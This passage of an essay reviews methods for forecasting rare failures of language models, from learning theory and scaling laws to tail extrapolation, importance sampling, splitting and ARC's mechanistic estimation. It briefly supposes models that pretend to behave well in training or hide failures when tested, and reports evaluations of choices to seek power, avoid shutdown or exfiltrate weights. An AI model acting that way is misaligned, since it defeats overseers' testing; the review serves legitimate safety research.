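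The formula is much less reliable for networks like those behind chatbots. It describes a limit in which a network's internal representation of its inputs stays fixed, whereas ordinary networks learn useful features of the data and often need far fewer examples as a result. Simon agreed when Imbue's interviewer remarked that the theory doesn't apply very well to anything realistic.

### Scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer

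Two other successes do apply to the largest models. *Scaling laws* describe how the final test loss falls as developers add computing power, data or parameters. Within one family of designs, the loss follows a power law, which is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. If the exponent were 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in computing power would cut the loss by 21%.

Developers can fit the exponents on smaller models, but Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet derive them for realistic systems. A scaling law also doesn't determine what a model will be able to do. Hoogland (2025) says in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that performance on any particular test is much harder to predict than the loss. Rare failures should be even harder to predict, since they hardly affect the loss.

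*Hyperparameter transfer* helps developers choose settings for models that are too expensive to train repeatedly. The best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a wide one. Theorists write the learning rate as η₀ × widthᶜ, do the same for other settings, and ask which exponents give sensible training as the width goes to infinity. With exponents that neither stall training nor make it blow up, the network's features either stay frozen or change as it learns. Developers want the features to change, so they use the exponents that theory gives for that case and find η₀ by tuning a small model. Simon and colleagues show an experiment with language models of different widths. With standard settings, the best learning rate falls as the models get wider, but with the theoretical exponents it hardly changes.

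Simon compares this to testing a small model of a bridge before building the real one, which works only if engineers know how the strength of materials changes with size. The comparison works well for training costs. But the "best" setting here is the one that gives the lowest average loss, and two models trained with the same well-chosen learning rate could still fail on different rare inputs.

People disagree about how much the theory has helped in practice. Simon told Imbue that developers used hyperparameter transfer a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post on an AI safety forum about the case for learning mechanics, calls the technique the notable exception in a field with few practical results. Its author had also heard from engineers that academic theories of this kind had not been useful for large language models, and thinks people could have found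 the scaling rules by experiment or with toy models. Simon and the reviewer could both be partly right if companies use rules that resemble the theory but found or adjusted them by trial and error.

### How such a theory could make AI safer

Simon and colleagues don't claim that learning mechanics will prove any system safe. Simon told Imbue that safety is where people would most like guarantees, but that an end-to-end theory of deep learning, one like the older generalisation bounds for simple models, is probably some way off. Until then, he said, partial understanding would give people "a foot in the door" when they oversee powerful systems, so they wouldn't have to trust AI systems to police themselves.

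Much of the argument depends on *universality*, the tendency of different networks to learn similar things. If models share their main internal structures, a discovery about one could apply to many, and safety researchers might not have to start again with each release. Besides the image generators that make nearly identical pictures, Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the internal representations of language models become more like those of vision models as the language models improve. They also cite 2026 work showing that this apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Daniel Kunin, who led the paper with Simon, warned in the Imbue interview that very different objects can look alike in high dimensions.

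A theory of training might also predict which structures a network will contain. Kunin and Simon studied networks that learn modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. They proved, within a simplified account of training, why such networks represent numbers as waves. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their answers, had already found these waves. Simon and colleagues think theory can help that field by explaining how mechanisms form and by testing assumptions, such as the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. This seems to be the most promising way for learning mechanics to contribute to safety, because a mechanism can affect behaviour on inputs that no test includes. But the theory would have to predict rarely used mechanisms as well as common ones, and arithmetic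 networks provide little evidence about whether it can.

#### Steam engines

Hoogland of Timaeus, a research group that applies theory to AI safety, argues from the history of steam power. Engineers improved steam engines by tinkering, and boiler pressures rose. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steamboat at Norwich and killed ten people. Parliament set up a committee, which recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests. The committee also asked for research into how gases behave. Thermodynamics followed some decades later.

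In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that trial and error is not enough when people push a technology far outside its normal conditions. They add that nobody could run a modern nuclear power station safely without nuclear physics and thermodynamics. AI systems may likewise change the world so much that their past behaviour becomes a poor guide.

The history also gives some support to people who would rather work on safeguards. The committee could recommend valves, better iron and pressure tests before thermodynamics existed. Hoogland compares these measures to guardrails, more interpretable designs and tests for dangerous capabilities, and considers them necessary but not sufficient. The nuclear example supports the case for theory more strongly, because reactor designers relied on theory from the start.

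### How data shapes what a network learns

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues start from the fact that two networks can do equally well on their training data but work differently inside, and so behave differently on new inputs. This is hard to reconcile with universality. In the worst case, a model behaves well in training only because it is pretending. They point out that most methods for making models behave well, including training on human preferences, work by changing the data. Developers therefore need to know how data shapes a network's internal structure, and how that structure shapes its behaviour on new inputs.

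For this they turn to *singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. It describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting of the weights and favours those that best explain the data. With n examples, the learner prefers the region of weights with the lowest value of

n × loss + c × ln n

The number c, called the *learning coefficient*, is lower for simpler solutions, which occupy broader valleys in the loss. Suppose a simple solution is slightly wrong and a complex one is right. If their losses differ by g and their coefficients by d, the learner prefers the simple solution as long as n/ln n is below d/g. With g = 0.001 nats and d = 50, it switches to the right solution at about 670,000 examples.

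Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that, because human values are complicated, a model could satisfy most of the training data with a simpler and more dangerous rule. Even if the data perfectly specified good behaviour, there might be too little data for training to favour the right solution over the simpler one.

The formula implies that an ideal learner with enough data would drop even some rare errors. Suppose the simple solution makes the 20-nat error from the earlier example once in a billion words, so that g is 2 × 10⁻⁸. With d = 50 again, the learner switches to the right solution at about 62 billion words, and the largest language models train on trillions. But the learner would need far more data if the right solution were much more complex, and a safety dataset of a million examples would be much too small. If the dangerous inputs never occur in training, g is zero and the learner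 never switches.

Real training follows a single path through the weights and is not an ideal learner, but there is some evidence that the theory is still a good guide. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment in which small networks built like language models first approached a simple general solution, then moved to a complex one that memorised the training tasks. We would expect this order from the theory if training steps play the role of examples. Timaeus reports that it has confirmed several of the theory's key predictions and applied the techniques to models with billions of parameters.

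Hoogland says the theory already explains how well an ideal learner performs on new data from the same distribution. For a slightly different distribution, it can estimate how some average property of the model would change, such as how toxic its replies are. Larger shifts would need further correction terms, and Hoogland can only hope that a few will be enough. Inputs designed to defeat a model's safeguards are unlikely to be only a slight shift in distribution.

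### Gases and fractures

*Quick Paper Review* raises a more basic objection than the shortage of practical uses. Its author sees no hope that learning mechanics will reveal the algorithms inside any particular network, let alone provide a rigorous way to audit one. This matters to a safety auditor because a theory that holds for typical networks can still fail for the one a company releases.

A reader's comment below the review draws a similar distinction from physics. Almost any large collection of molecules can behave like a gas, whatever the details, but the force needed to break a piece of metal can depend on the particular piece. The commenter, who was defending theory, considers it a great achievement of statistical physics to have found out which properties depend on the details. The commenter expects neural networks to show a spectrum between these two extremes and thinks a theory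 of data is what's missing.

Gas laws can give the pressure in a steam engine's boiler, but whether the boiler bursts also depends on its weakest plate. In deep learning, average loss is more like the pressure, and a rare catastrophic failure seems more like the burst. But nobody has shown that every rare failure is specific to one network. Some might come from the data or the training method and appear in almost every model, in which case a theory of typical networks could help find them.

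Simon and colleagues anticipate some of these criticisms and reply that "local theories" of small parts of deep learning can be useful long before anyone understands a whole language model. They give scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer as examples. They also expect people to study networks at several levels, with learning mechanics as the physics, interpretability as the biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals as the psychology. Learning mechanics is the level furthest from psychology, but interpretability would still depend on it, as biology depends on physics.

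These are good reasons to pursue the theory, but they leave auditing a particular model to interpretability. Engineering may offer a better answer to the fracture analogy, because theory does help engineers with individual specimens. Inspectors know from theory that long cracks are more dangerous than short ones, so they know what to measure. Learning mechanics does not yet have a comparable warning sign for neural networks. None of the ten open problems that Simon and colleagues list is specifically about rare failures, but one of them, finding a formal definition of the features that networks learn, might help inspectors decide where to look.

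## The case for forecasting rare failures statistically

Statisticians often forecast extremes without a detailed theory of their causes. A hydrologist can use a river's highest level in each of the past 100 years to estimate the level it will exceed once in 1,000 years, without modelling any rain. Such estimates use *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima and high quantiles. Some AI researchers use it to forecast the failures of language models.

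Markov's inequality puts only weak limits on rare failures because it allows for every possible distribution of losses. Forecasters assume that the tail of the distribution has a regular shape, which they estimate from the most extreme cases they have. The assumption could be wrong, but they can check it by using a small test to predict the results of a larger one.

### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

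A query can get a refusal and still have some chance of getting a harmful reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*, p. Even if a model gives harmless replies to all 1,000 queries in a test, their elicitation probabilities may differ by many orders of magnitude, and the highest ones show how close the model came to failing.

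The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure p for every query in the evaluation set.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and goes to infinity as p approaches 1, so no forecast can give a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the fraction S of evaluation queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative.
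4. Extend the line. The riskiest of n queries should be roughly at the level that one query in n exceeds, so set S = 1/n. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. A straight-line extrapolation halves the exponent with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. A developer who had seen no harmful replies could therefore forecast that the riskiest of 10,000 queries would have a probability of about 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10⁻¹.

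The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution. One type is the *Gumbel* distribution, and ln S is very nearly a straight line in its tail. Jones and colleagues chose this type partly by analogy with scaling laws, since trying more queries is a little like training for longer. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the case for using it depends on how accurately it predicts rare failures.

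#### How good the forecasts were

The researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries as an evaluation set to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and the base model behind each. To save computing time, they mostly defined p as the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence with harmful content, which they could calculate without generating replies.

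They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, which is the same as assuming that −ln p has a log-normal distribution. The bell curve depends only on the mean and standard deviation of the scores. For instance, it puts the score that one query in 100,000 exceeds at 4.26 standard deviations above the mean. In an evaluation set of 1,000, the 990 queries outside the top ten largely determine the mean and standard deviation. Jones and colleagues therefore describe the bell-curve method as extrapolating from average behaviour, and the comparison shows how well typical queries predict extreme ones.

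For the riskiest query, the bell curve was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250), compared with 1.7 (a factor of about 50) for the tail fit. The bell curve underestimated the probability in 72% of cases, and the tail fit did so in 34%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers a false sense of security.

| What the researchers forecast | Tail fit: average error (orders of magnitude) | Bell curve: average error (orders of magnitude) |
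|---|---|---|
| Risk of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The bell curve's forecasts were worst for the share of queries above a threshold, because a moderate error in the height of the tail becomes a huge error in how often queries exceed the threshold. Its error on the chemical and biological queries grew with more data, from 3.3 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 4.0 with 1,000, while the error of the tail fit fell slightly. This is good evidence that the average query did not predict the riskiest ones well, at least when a bell curve was used to link them.

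The third row of the table covers the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one reply. This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky.

The last row comes from a test of ordinary use. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, for fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer would let it gain power, avoid being shut down or smuggle out its own weights. They note that a model's answers to such questions might not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

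An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, is large. The tail fit came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. With an evaluation set of 100 queries, the tail fit was no better than the bell curve at forecasting the riskiest of 10,000, but with 1,000 queries it was clearly better.

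The forecasts were much more accurate in a smaller test that more closely resembled real misuse. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error for the riskiest query was 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, the probabilities in this test were much higher, which made them easier to measure.

Forecasts with errors like these can still help with decisions. In another experiment, a team with a fixed budget wanted to find the riskiest query it could, and had to choose between generating many queries with a cheap model and fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better more often. When the options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

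### Importance sampling

These forecasts need an elicitation probability for every query. The probability of one fixed sentence is cheap to calculate, but a harmful reply can take countless forms. Sampling replies until some turn out harmful is very slow when p is tiny. *Importance sampling* speeds this up by drawing replies from another model, which gives harmful ones more often, and correcting for the difference. If the original model gives reply x with probability p(x) and the other model gives it with probability q(x), the estimate is the average of

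h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

over replies from the other model, where h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one.

Suppose a model can give only two harmful replies to some query. It gives reply A with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷ and reply B with probability 8 × 10⁻⁷, so its failure probability is one in a million. A second model gives A 10% of the time and B 40% of the time. Dividing each reply's probability under the first model by its probability under the second gives both replies a weight p/q of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Out of 1,000 replies from the second model, about 500 will be harmful, so the estimate of the first model's failure probability will be about 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁶/1,000, or one in a million, with a typical error of about 3%. Getting the same precision by sampling from the first model would take about a billion replies.

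The method works badly if the other model rarely produces some kinds of failure. If it produces A in half its replies but B in only one in 10,000, the weight of B becomes 0.008. There is a 90% chance that B won't appear among 1,000 replies, and the estimate will then be about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is five times too low. If B appears once, the estimate will be about eight times too high. The estimates are right on average, but most of them are falsely reassuring, and B's absence can't be detected from the sample.

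Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to harmful replies from five small language models. They first showed how much a test of one reply per request can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% on the one-reply test but 64% after 10,000 samples, so its difference from Llama did not show up in the one-reply test.

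Importance sampling gave about the same estimates as direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and it could measure probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ with 500 replies. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request. A reply with a probability of 10⁻⁴ appears only once on average in that many samples, so estimates far below that level are unchecked.

The estimates take little compute, which also made it practical to measure how much wording matters. Besides the jumps for Phi-4 and Llama, harmless rewording of the question about xenophobia raised the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.02% to 45%.

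Angell and colleagues deal with this sensitivity by treating wordings as a population. If a fraction F of queries have a risk of at most τ, the chance that the riskiest of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the maximum risk in the other 70% quite accurately. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues' because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and, since the split was random, most of the original requests probably had rewordings in both groups.

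### Rarer events and harder tests

Research on estimating very low probabilities in language models began with Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center. Their *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies how often a random input makes a model output a particular *token* (a word or piece of a word) next. The models were small and always chose the most likely token, so only the inputs were random. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, through the models. Even with that many inputs, a token with a probability of one in a billion came up only about four times.

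The methods tested included importance sampling on the inputs and extrapolation from the network's internal activity. The extrapolation method splits each recorded internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 10,000 recorded states give 100 million artificial ones. This treats the parts as independent, which they may not be. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to give estimates that were too high.

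Parulekar and Liu also introduced a new way to score such estimates. Wu and Hilton's main score gave an estimate of zero an infinite penalty, which they dealt with by adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, but nobody would have those in practice. The new score is finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. It is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters can't expect to score better by reporting anything other than their best estimate.

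The best-scoring method depended on the penalty for errors. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, Parulekar and Liu's method scored best on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. With a heavy penalty for underestimates, the recombination method scored best because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer the recombination method, even though its estimates are less accurate.

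#### Splitting

Parulekar and Liu's method is a form of *splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a failure has a probability of one in a million, researchers might define six stages leading to it, each reached by one in ten samples from the stage before. They draw 1,000 samples, keep the 100 that get furthest, make new samples from those, and repeat. Multiplying the six fractions gives 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This takes several thousand samples instead of many millions. The method requires a score that measures how close each sample is to failure.

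*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to half-written replies. At regular points, the researchers sort the replies into groups, copy those in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the replies' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. They prove that the estimate is right on average however they choose the groups, but poorly chosen groups make it very noisy.

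Liu and colleagues estimated how often a tiny model writes a toxic story, an event with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The best grouping was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Random groups were less than a fifth as efficient, and most runs with them returned zero. The reference figure came from about a million direct samples, which would contain only 13 toxic stories, so the figure could easily be off by a quarter. The small reported differences in accuracy between the better methods are therefore not very informative.

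The new method had a clearer advantage when they widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling. Importance sampling had concentrated on the original definition, so reusing its samples gave estimates about 60% too low for the widest one. Most versions of the new method stayed within about 2%. This matters for safety because people often revise their view of what counts as harmful.

#### Probabilities down to one in a billion

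*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction in computing. Its method uses importance sampling but improves the other model over many rounds, monitoring how uneven the weights become. Yang, Mittal and colleagues tested it on 319 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, the method used on average over 800 times less computing than direct sampling, even counting the computing needed to prepare the other model. With only 128 samples per estimate, about 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of 15 of the true probability.

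In most of these events, one chosen token appeared somewhere in a short text. The researchers picked such events because they could calculate the true probabilities independently, from the probability the model gives the token at each step. For a general event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, a reference value would take about 10¹¹ direct samples. The method saved less computing on harder events, where three tokens all had to appear, in any order. The best saving was 11-fold, and direct sampling took less computing for the more common combinations. Harmful replies can take far more forms than three tokens can, so the 800-fold figure may not apply to them.

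All the methods so far, except direct sampling and fully black-box splitting, use probabilities or internal activity that companies rarely reveal. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only prompts and replies. It draws artificial prompts from a fixed random process and uses splitting to find those that make a model write at enormous length or repeat itself. The paper estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, would write at least 20,000 tokens in reply to about one in 3,000 of these artificial prompts. This estimate took 3,700 prompts, and direct sampling with the same number would probably have produced only one or two such replies. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%.

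### What the forecasts assume

Each of these estimates applies to a particular source of queries. Eshra and colleagues built prompts from the vocabularies of different models and found that the choice of vocabulary could change a failure rate by up to a factor of 100. One Nvidia model wrote at excessive length for 55% of prompts from one source and 0.9% of prompts from another. The researchers therefore say that their figures are for comparing models and do not estimate how often failures happen in use.

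Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They say developers can get realistic queries from past use or a small public trial, and they hope that for many risks these will resemble future queries. They accept that queries can change as attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it. Their best answer is to keep forecasting after release, by tracking the highest elicitation probability in real traffic and estimating how much longer the model can run at low risk. That would catch a gradual change in queries, but probably not an attack that works the first time someone tries it.

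The estimates also depend on the catastrophe detector. Jones and colleagues used fixed sentences and keywords. Angell and colleagues used a language model as the judge. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and could miss harm from a sufficiently capable misaligned model. They add that better judges will cost more to run, so reducing the number of samples will matter more. But importance sampling reproduces the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the estimate cannot fall much below 10⁻⁴, however safe the model is.

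The test must also pick up some sign of the failures. If a researcher samples 500 replies to a query and none is harmful, the estimated p is zero and the query has no usable score. Importance sampling can reach much lower probabilities, but only for failures that the other model produces. Yang and colleagues warn that even when the weights and replies look healthy, the sampling may have missed some routes to a failure. They also point out that Angell and colleagues need examples of the harmful behaviour to set up their method. Yang and colleagues' method needs no examples, but it does need a measurable signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely.

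The hardest assumption to check is that the evaluation set reaches the part of the tail that matters. Suppose a phrase makes a model fail every time, and one query in a million contains it. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including the phrase. If it doesn't, the ten highest scores, and therefore the forecast, will be the same as if the phrase were harmless. The tail could change abruptly like this by accident, or because a model hides a failure on purpose.

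Jones and colleagues recognise that an evaluation set may be too small to show the extreme tail, and that a forecast from ten queries depends heavily on which ones are sampled. They suggest checking which type of extreme-value distribution fits each case and adding margins of error. They also expect the method to extend to billions of queries, with "only slightly more extrapolation" on the plot. But their tests covered at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 queries to a day's traffic of three billion would take six and a half. In their budget experiment, the forecasts already tended to be too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further.

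Developers could instead search directly for inputs that cause failures. Jones and colleagues argue that a search may find failures too rare to matter, or miss real ones because it covers the wrong inputs. They recommend using search alongside forecasting, since the two methods depend on different assumptions. A search might find the dangerous phrase in the example above, but the developer would still have to estimate how often users will type it.

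## The case for computing failure rates from the weights

Statistical forecasts need a sample that shows some sign of the failure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to do without one. A network's weights determine how it responds to every input, including inputs that no test contains, so in principle someone could use the weights to calculate how often it will fail. ARC wants to estimate the failure probability

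P(C(M(x)) = 1)

for a model M, a catastrophe detector C and random inputs x from a distribution D, without ever finding an input on which M fails. If D is the process by which a red team writes its prompts, the estimate gives the chance that the team's next prompt succeeds, even if none has succeeded before.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that flags an output only when three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds with probability 10⁻⁶, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The failure probability is then 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing one failure would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take only about three million.

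Three million inputs would give a very rough answer, because a million inputs have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million condition. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take 100 million inputs per condition. That is still three billion times fewer than direct sampling needs.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the conditions being independent. If a hidden link between them raised the failure probability to 10⁻⁹, the estimate would be a billion times too low, and three million inputs would have only a 0.3% chance of including one where all three conditions held. So the evidence for independence has to come from the network's structure. Real networks won't split neatly into three conditions, and ARC expects a full explanation of a network to be about as large as the network itself and perhaps as hard for people to understand. ARC plans to write explanations in a formal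 language and have an algorithm turn them into estimates.

### The presumption of independence

ARC's methods begin by treating quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to, which it calls the *presumption of independence*. Take the logical circuit (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃), where each x is set by a fair coin flip. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so presuming independence gives a probability of 1/16 that the whole circuit is true. The right answer is 1/8, because both brackets contain x₂. Anyone who notices the shared input can correct the estimate. ARC is betting that whenever the presumption goes badly wrong, there is a structural reason of this kind that can be given in an explanation.

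For a neural network, the simplest version of this approach is *Gaussian propagation*. It describes the values in each layer by a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and works out the bell curve for the next layer, without running the network on any input. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and a layer has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁)

h₂ = max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)

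The calculation goes as follows:

1. Before the maximum, the two neurons hold x₁ and 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.
2. Taking the maximum with zero gives each neuron a mean of 1/√(2π) = 0.399 and a mean square of 0.5. The variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.
3. The new covariance is roughly the old one times the chance that each neuron is positive, or 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. (The exact figure is 0.18.)
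4. The method now treats h₁ and h₂ as a pair of bell curves with these means, variances and covariance, and moves on to the next layer.

Suppose the next layer adds h₁ and h₂, and a total above 4 counts as a failure. The total has a mean of 0.798 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.982. A total of 4 is 3.23 standard deviations above the mean, so the bell curve gives a failure probability of 0.0006, or 1 in 1,600. The true probability is 0.0127, or 1 in 79, so the method's estimate is 20 times too low even though its mean is exactly right.

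Most of this error comes from treating the total as a bell curve. Each neuron's output is zero half the time and has a long upper tail, so the total is lopsided. Using the exact covariance would raise the estimate only to about 1 in 1,200.

#### When two layers calculate the same thing

Ignoring links between layers can cause much larger errors. The Alignment Research Center describes a network whose first layer outputs its input x and h(x), where h is a complicated function that equals 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest. The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always do, so the network always outputs 1. But a method that describes one layer at a time doesn't capture how h(x) depends on x, so it treats the two results as independent coin flips and estimates that they agree half the time.

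If a catastrophe required 30 such checks to pass, each with its own function, the method would estimate its probability as 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion, even though the catastrophe was certain.

Both layers depend on the same h(x), and treating it as a single coin flip gives the correct estimate. This requires modelling all the layers together, which is partly why ARC considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed. That approach has nevertheless produced ARC's best result so far, on networks that are very unlikely to contain such repeated calculations.

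### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a standard for judging its methods, the *matching sampling principle*, which is a conjecture that some estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computing. ARC states it for a network M, now including the detector, with weights θ. The network takes a random input x and a second input c, called the context. For every network design there should be an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights there should be an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights. For every ε above zero, G(θ, π, c, ε) should meet three conditions:

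- It takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run M on 1/ε² inputs.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of M's output. This is the error that we would expect from averaging 1/ε² random samples.
- It is mechanistic.

The context prevents the estimator from just copying an answer written into the explanation, because a short explanation can't contain the answers for every possible context.

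ARC believes the principle because it thinks an average shouldn't differ much from a crude estimate without a cause. Suppose the crude estimate for a circuit with 100 input bits is 0.5 and the true average is 0.49, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. If the cause is that parts of the circuit share inputs, an explanation can include that fact. Or perhaps the circuit uses only its first 10 bits and happens to output 1 in 49% of the 1,024 possible cases. An explanation can then include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can check all 1,024 cases. If it has time to check only 512, it will do only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle is only that an estimator can match sampling.

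#### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". This is a serious gap, because sampling meets the other two conditions, so the principle would be trivial without the requirement that estimates be mechanistic. Loosely, a mechanistic estimate follows from the network's structure and doesn't assume that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones.

Suppose a crude analysis of a network with n input bits suggests that its average output is 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs checked. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 known cases and keeps its estimate of 0 for the rest. It could return 1 only with an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

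Refusing to extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones seems excessively cautious for an ordinary network. It makes more sense for a model that might behave well only when it recognises a test, because a hundred good results would then be poor evidence about the other inputs. According to one researcher at ARC, a mechanistic estimator may still examine randomly selected inputs, as long as it does not extrapolate from them to the rest.

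#### Why a match is not enough for rare failures

If a failure has probability p, the variance of the detector's output is about p, so the principle allows a squared error of about ε² × p. An estimator that always returned zero would have a squared error of p², which is below that limit whenever p is below ε². With time for a million runs, ε² is one in a million, so zero would be an acceptable estimate for any failure rarer than that.

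The case for safety therefore depends on outperforming sampling. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every possible network to do much better than sampling on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit. The three-condition example shows how large the gain could be when the structure is simple and known.

### Building the explanation during training

An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm turns a string of random bits into a network's weights. A companion algorithm takes the same random bits and produces the explanation in at most a fixed multiple of the training time. It would follow the training run and record each piece of structure as it formed. If this took as long as training, it would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice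 for avoiding a catastrophe. Following the training run may also be the only way to understand a network that can't be understood from its finished weights.

This version of the standard limits the average error over training runs as well as contexts, so an estimator could meet it and still be badly wrong about the one model that a company releases.

The estimator also has to accept the explanation without checking it. ARC imagines a training process that tries many random sets of weights and keeps a particularly unlucky one. The companion algorithm can report that the weights are unlucky, but it can't prove this in a short explanation. Letting the estimator check such claims would multiply its running time by roughly the number of weights, and ARC doubts this would be feasible in practice.

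### Wide networks with random weights

ARC began with random weights because every network starts training with them. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) showed that the weights alone can give a better estimate of a network's average output than running it. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the basic kind of neural network.

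Their method, *cumulant propagation*, extends Gaussian propagation. *Cumulants* are a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first are the means, and the second are the variances and covariances. For a bell curve, all cumulants after the second are zero. The third measure lopsidedness, and higher ones measure subtler departures from a bell curve. The two-neuron example went wrong because it ignored these later cumulants.

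In a wide network with random weights, each neuron sums many small contributions from the previous layer. The distribution of such a sum is close to a bell curve, so its higher-order cumulants are small and the first few cumulants are enough to approximate it. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n neurons per layer, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

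This works only if the method calculates each neuron's variance more accurately than its covariances with other neurons. The two-neuron example used exact variances and approximated only the covariance. When Wu and colleagues removed refinements of this sort, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

#### How much faster it is

For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε², because each of the 1/ε² runs uses about n² weights per layer. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The proof covers networks of fixed depth when ε² is at most about 1/n². It also assumes that the function applied in each layer is a polynomial, which max(0, x) is not, although they think they could remove this restriction.

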